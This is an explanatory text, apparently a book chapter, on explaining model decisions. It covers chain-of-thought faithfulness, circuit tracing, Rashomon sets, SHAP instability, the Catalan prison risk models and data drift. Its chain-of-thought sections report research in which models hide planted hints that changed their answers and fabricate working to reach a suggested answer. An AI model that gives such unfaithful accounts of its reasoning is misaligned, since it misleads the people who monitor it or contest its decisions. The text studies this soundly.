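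Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be part of the calculation. The model generates each word from all the text so far, so once it has written an intermediate result, such as "13", it can use that number in the next line. An explanation requested after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. But a model can also reach its answer through steps it never writes down, and then even the reasoning written beforehand plays no part in producing the answer.

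Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Each step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer comes from the steps. If someone slips the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" into the question and the model copies 32 into its last line without comment, the geometry above that line did not produce the answer.
- The working mentions every important cause, though not every internal operation.
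- The reasoning is sound.

The last condition is an odd one, as Barez and colleagues half concede, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would contain its mistakes.

Researchers can test the first condition by changing the model's working. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the standard methods, which Lanham and co-authors developed in 2023: asking for the answer with no working, inserting a mistake, rewording the steps, or replacing them with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a mistake or filler, the model probably didn't need the working. Barez and colleagues report that a model whose working included "144 = 12 × 12" still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted that step. Models also correct mistakes without saying so. For example, a model may calculate a triangle's third side as 16, then add the correct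 length, 13, two lines later and get the perimeter right.

Tampering with a model's written reasoning has the same weakness as SHAP's use of impossible applicants. The model would rarely write the edited reasoning itself, so a changed answer may only show that it handles strange text badly.

### The hint test

Most of the figures quoted in this debate come from a different experiment, in which the researchers plant a cause and check whether the working mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, runs it like this:

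1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model's answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the working acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-changed answers for which the hint is acknowledged in the working. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and is acknowledged in the working for 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The other 60 answers don't count, because the hint didn't visibly change them.

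The third step can let in some false cases. A model that is unsure of its answer may switch to the hinted option by chance, and the test then wrongly counts its working as omitting the hint's influence. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, whose answers are harder to guess, and keeping only those the model answered correctly without the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations to identical prompts.

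Turpin and co-authors ran an early version of this test in 2023 on two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, say B. The models then often picked B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers.

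Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested reasoning models in a 2025 paper by Chen and co-authors, "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". The paper used six kinds of hint with questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. The models' written reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it. When training rewarded the models for using hints, they used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

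These rates are low, but they cover only two models and a hint planted in an exam question. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The tests can miss unfaithfulness too, because a model that always mentions the planted hint may still leave out other causes of its answer.

### The rates in 2026

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six categories of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the grader, classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

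A faithfulness rate depends on the test at least as much as on the model, so a higher rate a year later doesn't by itself show that models became more faithful. When Young retested DeepSeek-R1, its rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated in the meantime, and that the grader used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Other tests of DeepSeek-R1 also gave different results. It mentioned hints 59% of the time in a test by Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues. In a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, cited by Young, it reported 94.6% of harmful hints and under 2% of helpful ones.

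The choice of grader also matters. Young graded every case a second time with a procedure that accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint offered | Claude Sonnet 4 as grader | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
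| An answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether a model's reasoning depended on the hint. A model can name the professor, work through the problem, and present the professor's answer as its own. The phrase matcher accepts this, but a stricter reader would not. The choice of grader also changes the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B seventh of the twelve under one grader and first under the other.

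Comparisons between models in Young's study are more informative than the rates themselves, because every model faced the same questions. Size explained almost none of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Training seems to matter more. In Chua and Evans's test, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained as a reasoning model, mentioned them only 7% of the time.

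Most users read the answer and skip the working. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for words connected with the hint, using 10,506 cases from the same experiment in which the model chose the hinted option. Such words appeared only in the working in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any. Word matching is crude, since "source" or "pattern" can turn up for other reasons. The prompt also asked the models to select exactly one answer, so it isn't surprising that many answers left out the background. Even so, an applicant who receives only the final letter sees the less informative of the two texts.

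A correct answer is not evidence of faithful reasoning either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured how much answers depend on steps whose meaning does not support them, and found no consistent link between this dependence and whether the answer was right. Answers did tend to be less faithful when the model was uncertain, with its probabilities spread over several possible answers.

### Tracing the computation

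The other way to check a stated reason is to look inside the model. A single artificial neuron typically responds to many unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time explains little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at Anthropic get around this:

1. They train a second network to imitate some of the model's main layers. It has up to 30 million units, of which only a few hundred are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. (The researchers call these units features, which here doesn't mean inputs such as income.)
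2. They run one prompt and draw a graph of which active units fed into which others, and finally into the answer.
3. They cut the graph down to its most influential parts.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress a group of units, and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the imitation, which may work differently from the original.

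*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at the same time. In the approximate route, units for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a unit for sums near 92. In the route for the last digit, units for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a unit for sums ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The model combined the two results to answer 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

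The researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but it isn't what the graph shows. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. It learned to add through whatever adjustments made its sums come out right, and it learned to explain addition by imitating human-written explanations in its training text. Barez and colleagues think the mismatch has a more basic cause, which is that these networks do many things in parallel and a single line of prose can describe only one of them.

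This explanation came after the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues also traced how a hint affected a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it can't do unaided, and the prompt included a person's claim that the answer was 4. The graph showed the model working backwards. It divided 4 by 5, wrote 0.8 as though it had computed the cosine, and multiplied by 5 to reach 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did take the square root of 64 and was not influenced by a false hint.

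Tracing covers only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successes capture a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the imitation's reconstruction of the layers it replaces had an error of 21.7%. In a smaller test model, swapping in the imitation left the predicted next word unchanged only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easy cases. The graphs also leave out how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model answered B because B was marked internally as correct, but not how the model identified B as correct. This limitation matters for hint tests because most of them use multiple-choice questions.

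The gaps also limit what the addition example proves. It shows that the model's stated reason left out computations the model used, but it doesn't quite rule out that the model also carried the 1 in the part of the computation nobody traced.

Newer work tries to automate the search. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) track a model's internal states at each word it generates and train a classifier to detect where its stated reasoning departs from them. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) find the internal concepts that a model uses both in its stated reasoning and when it answers directly, suppress them, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They conclude that only suppressing the shared concepts, not just finding them, shows whether they drive the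 answer.

### When several internal accounts fit

Even a complete trace might not settle what a model computed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this either by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

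The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible account of how it worked. They found 85 different parts that could each do the whole task perfectly alone, and on average about 536 ways of reading each part as a sequence of logical steps. They also took two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as they would if the network followed that procedure. They found matches for both procedures, 159 in total. An account can therefore pass the intervention test, which is also the main safeguard in Anthropic's method, without being the only one that does.

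These are toy networks, and it isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. Larger networks had more competing accounts, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, and language models are both large and trained on an enormous number of tasks. Méloux and colleagues also discuss the practical reply that an account is good enough if it lets people correctly predict and control a model's behaviour, whether or not it is unique. An engineer fixing a fault can probably accept this. It is less satisfying for a rejected applicant who wants to know whether the bank's model used her postcode, if one valid account includes it and another doesn't.

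### Models built from named concepts

In August 2026 a team at Guide Labs tried to build a readable language model, though Rudin's advice to use readable models had seemed to have no equivalent for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that must pass its predictions through a layer of named concepts. The team first extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents, ranging from broad ones like sports to narrow ones like ranked-choice ballot counting, and used them to label over a trillion words and word parts of training text.

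Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate word $y$ a score $\ell_y$. In Steerling-8B this score is a plain sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that no named concept accounts for. Suppose the word "decline" scores 4.0, with 2.5 from a concept labelled "missed payments", 1.0 from "household debt" and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "missed payments" lowers the score to exactly 1.5, because the model makes its choice by adding up these numbers, just as the small loan model adds up points.

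The design also addresses the problem of impossible inputs. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so blanking out part of a prompt to see what it contributed produces the kind of input the model was trained on.

Steerling-8B's interpretable design appears to reduce performance only modestly. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That gap reflects both the design and the effect of less training. In a cleaner comparison, the team trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed constant with scale. Other interpretable designs have reduced performance more. Barez and colleagues describe models made readable by removing most of their internal connections,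 which would have to be far larger than ordinary models to perform equally well.

The sum explains only the last step, from concepts to word. An ordinary opaque network still determines how an application turns into 2.5 points of "missed payments", and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable. A concept's label can also be incomplete. In their example, a concept called "sports" might carry hidden information about gender, and the arithmetic would still be exact. If someone asks Steerling-8B in words why it made a choice, the reply is generated text like any other model's.

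### Useful though incomplete, or misleading

Barez and colleagues are more critical of stated reasons, and worry most about people whose work relies on them. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation. Among 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

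A model's written reasoning may be more informative when the model needs it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which such reasoning tended to be faithful, but also cites work showing that models keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that intervened on models' internal states during arithmetic. In large enough models, the intermediate steps made the correct solution more likely, while smaller models showed no such link. The evidence on how size affects faithfulness is conflicting. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises earlier tampering tests as finding less faithfulness in larger models, *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* summarises one of the same studies as finding more, and Young found no clear relationship.

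The two views are closer than they seem. Barez and colleagues also want to keep chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but they object to treating them as sufficient without further checks. How much an omission matters depends on what the reader wants to do. A chain of thought that shows only some of the causes can still help someone looking for a bug, because each cause is a lead, but someone contesting a decision needs to know about the cause that was left out.

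A language model's stated reasons for refusing a loan are probably less reliable than its written working for a long multiplication. The model needs written steps to multiply long numbers reliably, but it can assess an applicant in one pass and then write any number of plausible justifications. The bank can test these as it would a counterfactual explanation, by changing the applicant's record and running the model again, several times if the answers vary. If the refusal letter cites late payments, the bank should also try changing the applicant's postcode, which the letter doesn't mention.

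## Why the same data can yield different models and different reasons

A faithful explanation of a lending decision describes one model, but the bank could usually have trained others that predict repayment just as well. Some of those models would have accepted an applicant whom this one refused, and others would have refused her for a different reason. The explanation in her letter can therefore be accurate and still depend on which model the bank happened to train.

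### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the bank tests its models on 100 past applicants and knows each applicant's income and savings. For 90 of them, income and savings both correctly predict whether the person repaid or defaulted. For the other 10, the two give opposite predictions, and each is right about five people. The bank trains one model that uses only income and another that uses only savings.

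| Applicants | Income model | Savings model |
|---|---|---|
| 90 whose features agree | right | right |
| 5 whose income is the better guide | right | wrong |
| 5 whose savings are the better guide | wrong | right |
| **Accuracy** | 95% | 95% |

The bank has no reason to prefer either model on accuracy. For the 10 people whose features conflict, the models make opposite decisions, so whether they get a loan depends on which model the bank happened to pick. The other 90 get the same decision either way, but for different reasons. If both models refuse someone, SHAP attributes the refusal entirely to income under one model and entirely to savings under the other, and each explanation is faithful to its model.

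Researchers call the conflicting decisions predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) cites an argument by Emily Black and co-authors that multiplicity creates a "crisis of justifiability". If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved, the applicant has reason to question whether the decision was fair. The paper also cites evidence that predictions vary most for people near the cut-off, and that this variation disproportionately affects members of minority groups.

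The cause is called underspecification, a term from a 2022 paper by Alexander D'Amour and co-authors. A training procedure is underspecified when the data and the accuracy test leave many different models equally acceptable. Something else, often chance, then determines which one the bank uses.

### The Rashomon set

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) criticised statisticians for relying almost exclusively on models that assume a particular random process generated the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that one of his main arguments was that many different models can fit the same data equally well, so a statistician cannot tell which of them generated it. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

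Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into something researchers can measure. They define the Rashomon set as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L(f_{\text{ref}})+\epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models being considered, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and $L(f)$ is the expected error of model $f$. A model's expected error may exceed that of the reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ by at most $\epsilon$. The reference model can be a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how badly someone is hurt. Later researchers mostly use the most accurate model they can find.

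Some margin is reasonable because nobody can measure accuracy exactly. If the bank tests a model on 1,000 loans and gets 95% right, that figure would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points depending on which loans it happened to test. Another model that scores 94.5% may well be just as good.

Fisher and colleagues then asked how much the models in the set rely on a given feature. To measure this for one model, they scrambled the feature by giving each person someone else's value, then divided the model's error after scrambling by its error before. Suppose income points to repayment for half of the 100 applicants. Scrambling it makes the income model's predictions no better than chance, so its error rises from 5% to 50% and its reliance on income is 10. The savings model doesn't use income, so its error stays the same and its reliance on income is 1.

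Fisher and colleagues use the term "model class reliance" for the range between the lowest and highest values across the whole set. If these two models are the only ones in the set, the range for income is 1 to 10. The bottom of the range is often more informative than the top. If it is 1, at least one good model does not rely on the feature. If it is well above 1, every good model relies on the feature, and the bank would learn something about borrowers, not just about the model it happened to train.

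Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. They calculated how much a broad class of models could rely on race and sex while still predicting people's COMPAS scores fairly accurately from public records. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion holds only if at least one model in the class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders have no direct way to check. Computing the range for neural networks was also still an open problem.

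### Choosing, retraining and rerunning

An applicant who asks twice why the bank refused her could get different answers for any of three reasons:

- The bank has switched to another equally accurate model, as from income to savings.
- It has retrained the same kind of model on the same data with a new random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.
- It has kept the model and only rerun the explanation, which takes a new random sample of background customers.

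If the bank switches to another model or retrains the current one, and the resulting model now relies on savings, a faithful explanation has to include savings. If the bank only reruns the explanation, the model, the applicant and the decision stay the same, so any change in the reasons comes from the explanation method.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, retrained neural networks while separately varying three of the sources of randomness in training: the starting weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units to prevent memorising. They trained 100 networks for each setting, on three tabular datasets and two sets of images. They then kept the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen margin of the best in each pool, using margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

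On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, average accuracy stayed at about 86% or 87% whatever they varied. Yet for up to about half of the test photographs, at least two of the retained networks gave different labels. Researchers call this share ambiguity, and in the loan example it is 10%. Ambiguity can be high even when any two networks mostly agree, because a photograph counts if just one of as many as 100 networks labels it differently. Two networks that are each wrong about 14% of the photographs can disagree about at most 28% of them.

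The number of good models was a poor guide to how much they disagreed. On the tabular data, changing the starting weights usually left the fewest networks within the margin, because their accuracy varied more. But those few disagreed more about individual cases than the larger groups that differed only in data order or dropout. To compare the networks' reasons, Apicella and colleagues took pairs that gave the same answer for the same input, computed attributions with four methods, and checked how many of the top features the two shared. Networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest. On images, the source of randomness made less difference.

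### Running SHAP five times

To measure the effect of rerunning only the explanation, Hwang and colleagues kept each trained model fixed and used SHAP to explain every test case five times. Each run used a new sample of 100 background records, a size commonly used in SHAP's tutorials. They tested five types of model on four datasets: two on credit, one medical dataset on diabetes, and one census dataset on income.

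Five runs give ten pairs of explanations for each person. For each pair, the researchers checked whether the same three features ranked highest, and for three of the datasets they also reported how often the top feature changed. The table gives the results for FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, which had the highest disagreement on the top three features.

| Dataset | Records | Pairs whose top three differed | Pairs whose leading feature differed | People whose leading feature changed at least once |
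|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

A change in the top three features can be trivial, since the third and fourth may be almost tied. That seems to explain most of the changes on German Credit and Diabetes, where the leading feature rarely changed. It can't explain all of them on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on payments. There, two thirds of the people would have received a different main reason in at least one of five runs.

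The main reasons given for a prediction can change from run to run even when the model is confident. For one German Credit applicant, the model estimated a 0.94 probability of bad credit risk. In one run, the main reasons were the size of the loan, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. Across five runs, existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th. This was an extreme case. For the typical applicant in the same data, three features stayed near the top in every run.

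Using more background records makes SHAP's explanations more consistent. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, raising the sample from 100 records to 1,600 cut the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%, but required many more runs of the model. Choosing the 100 records more cleverly reduced changes in the top feature only from 42.9% to 32%. Hwang and colleagues also note that, with their setup, they could not fully separate the effect of the background sample from that of other random choices inside SHAP.

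They also compared rerunning SHAP with retraining the model. On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more, probably because a few hundred records don't narrow down the possible models much. On the two large ones, rerunning SHAP changed them more. A larger background sample could therefore make explanations much more stable for a bank with 45,000 loans, but it wouldn't fix the variation that retraining causes for a hospital with 400 patient records.

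### Stability scores and what they miss

All these changes can be invisible to a common measure of stability. Many researchers compare two explanations by the distance between them: they subtract one set of numbers from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Suppose two runs for a refused applicant give these attributions:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
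| Debt | −0.052 | −0.046 |
| Income | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| Late payments | −0.048 | −0.050 |
| Time with employer | −0.046 | −0.052 |

The distance is about 0.009, small beside a total of 0.196, but the ranking has reversed. The applicant's letter would list debt as the main reason after the first run and time with her employer after the second. When several features matter about equally, small errors can reorder them.

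In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the share of pairs whose distance exceeded the threshold for instability rounded to zero on every dataset. The threshold was lenient because it came from a simulation that divided the whole explanation partly at random. But the distance reflects the sizes of the numbers, which the ranking leaves out. An engineer who reads the numbers from either run would correctly conclude that four features matter about equally. When a letter turns those numbers into a ranked list of reasons, its reader can't see how close they were.

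A method can also be stable because it repeats the same discrepancy, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. For example, the shortcut of summarising the background records by clustering made SHAP's results on Give Me Some Credit much more consistent from run to run, but most of them still had a different top three from the one computed with the full background.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose a general score for stability:

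$$\text{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average distance between an explanation and the explanations that result from small, harmless changes. The changes include adding noise to the input, duplicating a feature, retraining the model, and shifting the data slightly. A perfectly stable explanation scores 1.

The score depends heavily on the choice of distance. With the ordinary distance, the two runs in the table above would score 0.99 despite the reversed ranking, so a bank that sends out ranked reasons needs a distance based on ranks. A high score also doesn't show that an explanation is right, since a program that attributed every refusal to late payments would score exactly 1. Sengupta and colleagues accept this and offer the score as a complement to tests of faithfulness. Some of the most stable measures in their tests describe how features and predictions are related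 across the whole dataset and don't explain individual decisions.

The requirement that explanations survive retraining is harder to defend. It applies when retraining barely changes the model's predictions, and switching from the income model to the savings model changes only 10 decisions in 100. Yet a faithful explanation must change for everyone. Penalising that change would reward methods that describe the data and ignore the model.

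### The Catalan prison models

The loan example shows the largest possible disagreement between two good models. If each model is wrong about 5 people in 100, they can disagree about at most 10, and only if they never make the same mistake. In practice, the same people are often hard for both models to predict, so the disagreement is often smaller.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, tested this on RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. The tool uses 43 features, such as age at first offence and level of education, and sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Prison staff consider the result when they advise on parole and sentence conditions.

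The researchers collected records of about 17,500 releases between 2010 and 2019 and checked who returned to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. They then trained simple scoring models that add up whole-number points, like the small loan model, and required that no sign of rehabilitation could raise a person's score. They looked for the models that treated demographic groups most evenly, considering only those with an error within one percentage point of the lowest they had found. This gave them 78 models, which they tested on 1,881 people released in 2019.

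For a randomly chosen person, two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction 91% of the time. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. To judge how good this is, Singh and Castillo proved that average agreement between $K$ models can never fall below

$$1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)-\delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of models that are wrong about a person and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$. For the two loan models, $\mu$ and $\delta$ are both 0.1 and the formula gives 90%, exactly the agreement they have. The floor is much lower for models that make more mistakes. Singh and Castillo's basic scoring models, trained before the search for fairer ones, were wrong about roughly 35% of the people released in 2019. At that error rate, the floor for 78 models is about 54%, far below the observed 91%.

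The models disagreed mostly about people whose scores were close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements on rehabilitation and fairness may have reduced disagreement by ruling out odder models, since earlier studies that required only accuracy often found more conflict, including on the COMPAS data. Their search had a time limit and didn't find every good model, so a search designed to find a good model that reverses a particular inmate's prediction might succeed for more than 30% of inmates.

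The result is more reassuring about decisions than about reasons. The points assigned to each feature varied considerably across the 78 models, and in a scoring model the points are the explanation. An inmate whom every model rates as high risk could still get different reasons depending on which model is used, as could the 90 applicants on whom the loan models agree.

When the models disagree about an inmate, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. The policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43% for their basic scoring models. But it missed 31% of those who returned, compared with 17% for the basic models and 84% for the current RisCanvi model.

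The policy also had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on people who reoffend and on people who don't) among the ways of combining models that the researchers tried, including averaging. Part of its success may come from a gap in the training data. For people released between 2015 and 2018, the data included only those who had already gone back to prison, because the others' five years weren't up. Models trained on too high a share of reoffenders tend to overestimate risk, and taking the lowest score corrects for that. The researchers reply that any such tool will have the same gap in its data when it goes into use.

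A bank could copy the policy by lending to anyone whom at least one good model accepts. All ten disputed applicants would then get loans. If half of them repay, accuracy is still 95%, but all five mistakes are now losses for the bank, and no reliable borrower among the ten is refused.

### Averaging, reporting a range, or choosing on purpose

The most common remedy is to average the scores of several models. This gives each applicant one decision and makes it depend less on chance, but it doesn't necessarily help the applicants the models disagree about. For the ten disputed applicants, one model's high score and the other's low score roughly cancel out, and the average lands near the cut-off. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, point out that averaging two different small groups of models from the same Rashomon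 set can therefore still give such people different answers. Averaging also doesn't help when the models agree but are all wrong. And a bank that averages 25 readable models no longer has a readable model, which makes its decisions harder to explain.

Haghighat and colleagues go further and edit the models so that they agree more often. Their procedure finds the two models that disagree most, uses held-out data to see which does worse on the disputed cases, and shifts that model's predictions towards the true outcomes and the group's average. It then repeats this with the next pair. With 25 models on each of four datasets, the procedure cut the rate of disagreement by 91% to almost 100%, while accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with simple averaging.

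For the ten applicants, the procedure would probably bring both models to a repayment probability of about one half. That prediction reflects the uncertainty, but it gives the bank no reason to accept or refuse them. The study also measured agreement only between predictions, so it doesn't show whether the edited models would reach those predictions for the same reasons.

The bank could instead tell people how much the reasons vary. Apicella and colleagues recommend that anyone who averages attributions also report how often each feature ranks near the top. Hwang and colleagues do this for the German Credit applicant whose explanation was unstable. Savings, for example, ranked between first and fourth and made the top three in three of five runs. Such a report is accurate but doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change.

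Ranges are more useful to an auditor, provided they show the features together. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each good model's reliance on all features at once. In the loan example, income and savings each have a range of 1 to 10. Taken separately, these ranges seem to allow a good model that uses neither feature. The combined picture has only two points, one for each model, and shows that a good model must use one feature or the other.

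Finally, the bank can choose deliberately from the Rashomon set. Apicella and colleagues cite Lesia Semenova and co-authors, who showed that when a problem has many good models, some of them are likely to be simple, and that noisy data tend to enlarge the set. Repayment and reoffending are both noisy, which may be why a list of three rules could match COMPAS. A bank that picks a simple model also gets an exact explanation without running SHAP.

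Fairness is another good basis for choosing. In the Catalan study, accepting one percentage point more error was enough to find models whose largest gap in error rates between any two groups was only about 5 points. The opaque method that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi had a largest gap of 11 points and was no better at predicting who would reoffend. Singh and Castillo also cite evidence that a model picked at random from the Rashomon set may discriminate much more than the fairest one in it, so settling for the first accurate model can do harm.

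Even when the bank chooses its model deliberately, ten applicants still receive decisions that an equally accurate model would reverse. The bank can at least defend how it chose, and it can run the other models in the background to identify those applicants. Banerjee and colleagues propose sending cases to a human expert when a group of models is close to evenly split or when small changes to the input would alter its predictions. The number of reviews depends on how much disagreement the bank tolerates. If one differing prediction triggered a review, the bank would check 10 files in 100, and the Catalan prisons would have had to check the cases of more than 560 of the 1,881 people released in 2019.

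## What happens to an explanation when the data or the model changes

A bank must eventually replace even a carefully chosen model, because its applicants and the economy change. Retraining can change the reasons for a decision even when the data stay the same. If the bank retrains on new data, a refused applicant may also spend a year following advice based on the old model.

### Data drift and concept drift

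Data drift is a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs a model receives. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, the probability of each outcome given those inputs. Suppose the bank opens a branch in a university town and starts to get applications from younger people with lower incomes. If someone who earns £30,000 and owes £5,000 is as likely to repay as before, the bank has only data drift. If interest rates then rise and the same person becomes more likely to default, that is concept drift, which can happen even if the mix of applicants stays the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites studies of clinical prediction models in which drift significantly worsened predictions when nobody regularly recalibrated or rechecked the models.

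Under either kind of drift, the model stays the same until someone retrains it. This raises two questions. While the bank keeps the old model, does its explanation method stay faithful for the new applicants? Once the bank retrains, do explanations of the old model still describe the new one?

Even if the model stays the same, its explanations may become less accurate when the data changes. For example, LIME's straight line may fit the model well around salaried people in their forties but badly around students, if the score curves more sharply around students.

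### A fraud detector over time

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examines both questions using a public set of about 590,000 payment transactions, a few per cent of them fraudulent. Ozechi sorted the transactions by date, trained a model on the earliest 60%, and divided the rest into four equal windows. The model was an Isolation Forest, which detects unusual transactions without using fraud labels. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and an unusual transaction ends up alone after only a few splits. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a transaction through these splits and scores a feature higher when a split on it leaves the transaction in a much smaller group.

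Ozechi first checked what kind of drift had occurred. Data drift was widespread, with between 54% and 70% of the 376 features having a significantly different distribution in the later windows than in the training period. To look for concept drift, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell old transactions from new ones. It was right about 70% of the time, and adding the fraud labels did not improve it. The labels should have helped if the link between features and fraud had changed, so the test found no sign of concept drift.

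The test of faithfulness went like this:

1. Take the five features that the explanation ranks highest for a transaction.
2. Replace their values with the median values from the training period.
3. Run the model again and measure how far the score moves, as a percentage of the original score.

A faithful explanation should identify features that greatly affect the score. ExIFFI passed this basic check, since replacing the feature it ranked highest changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing a random one.

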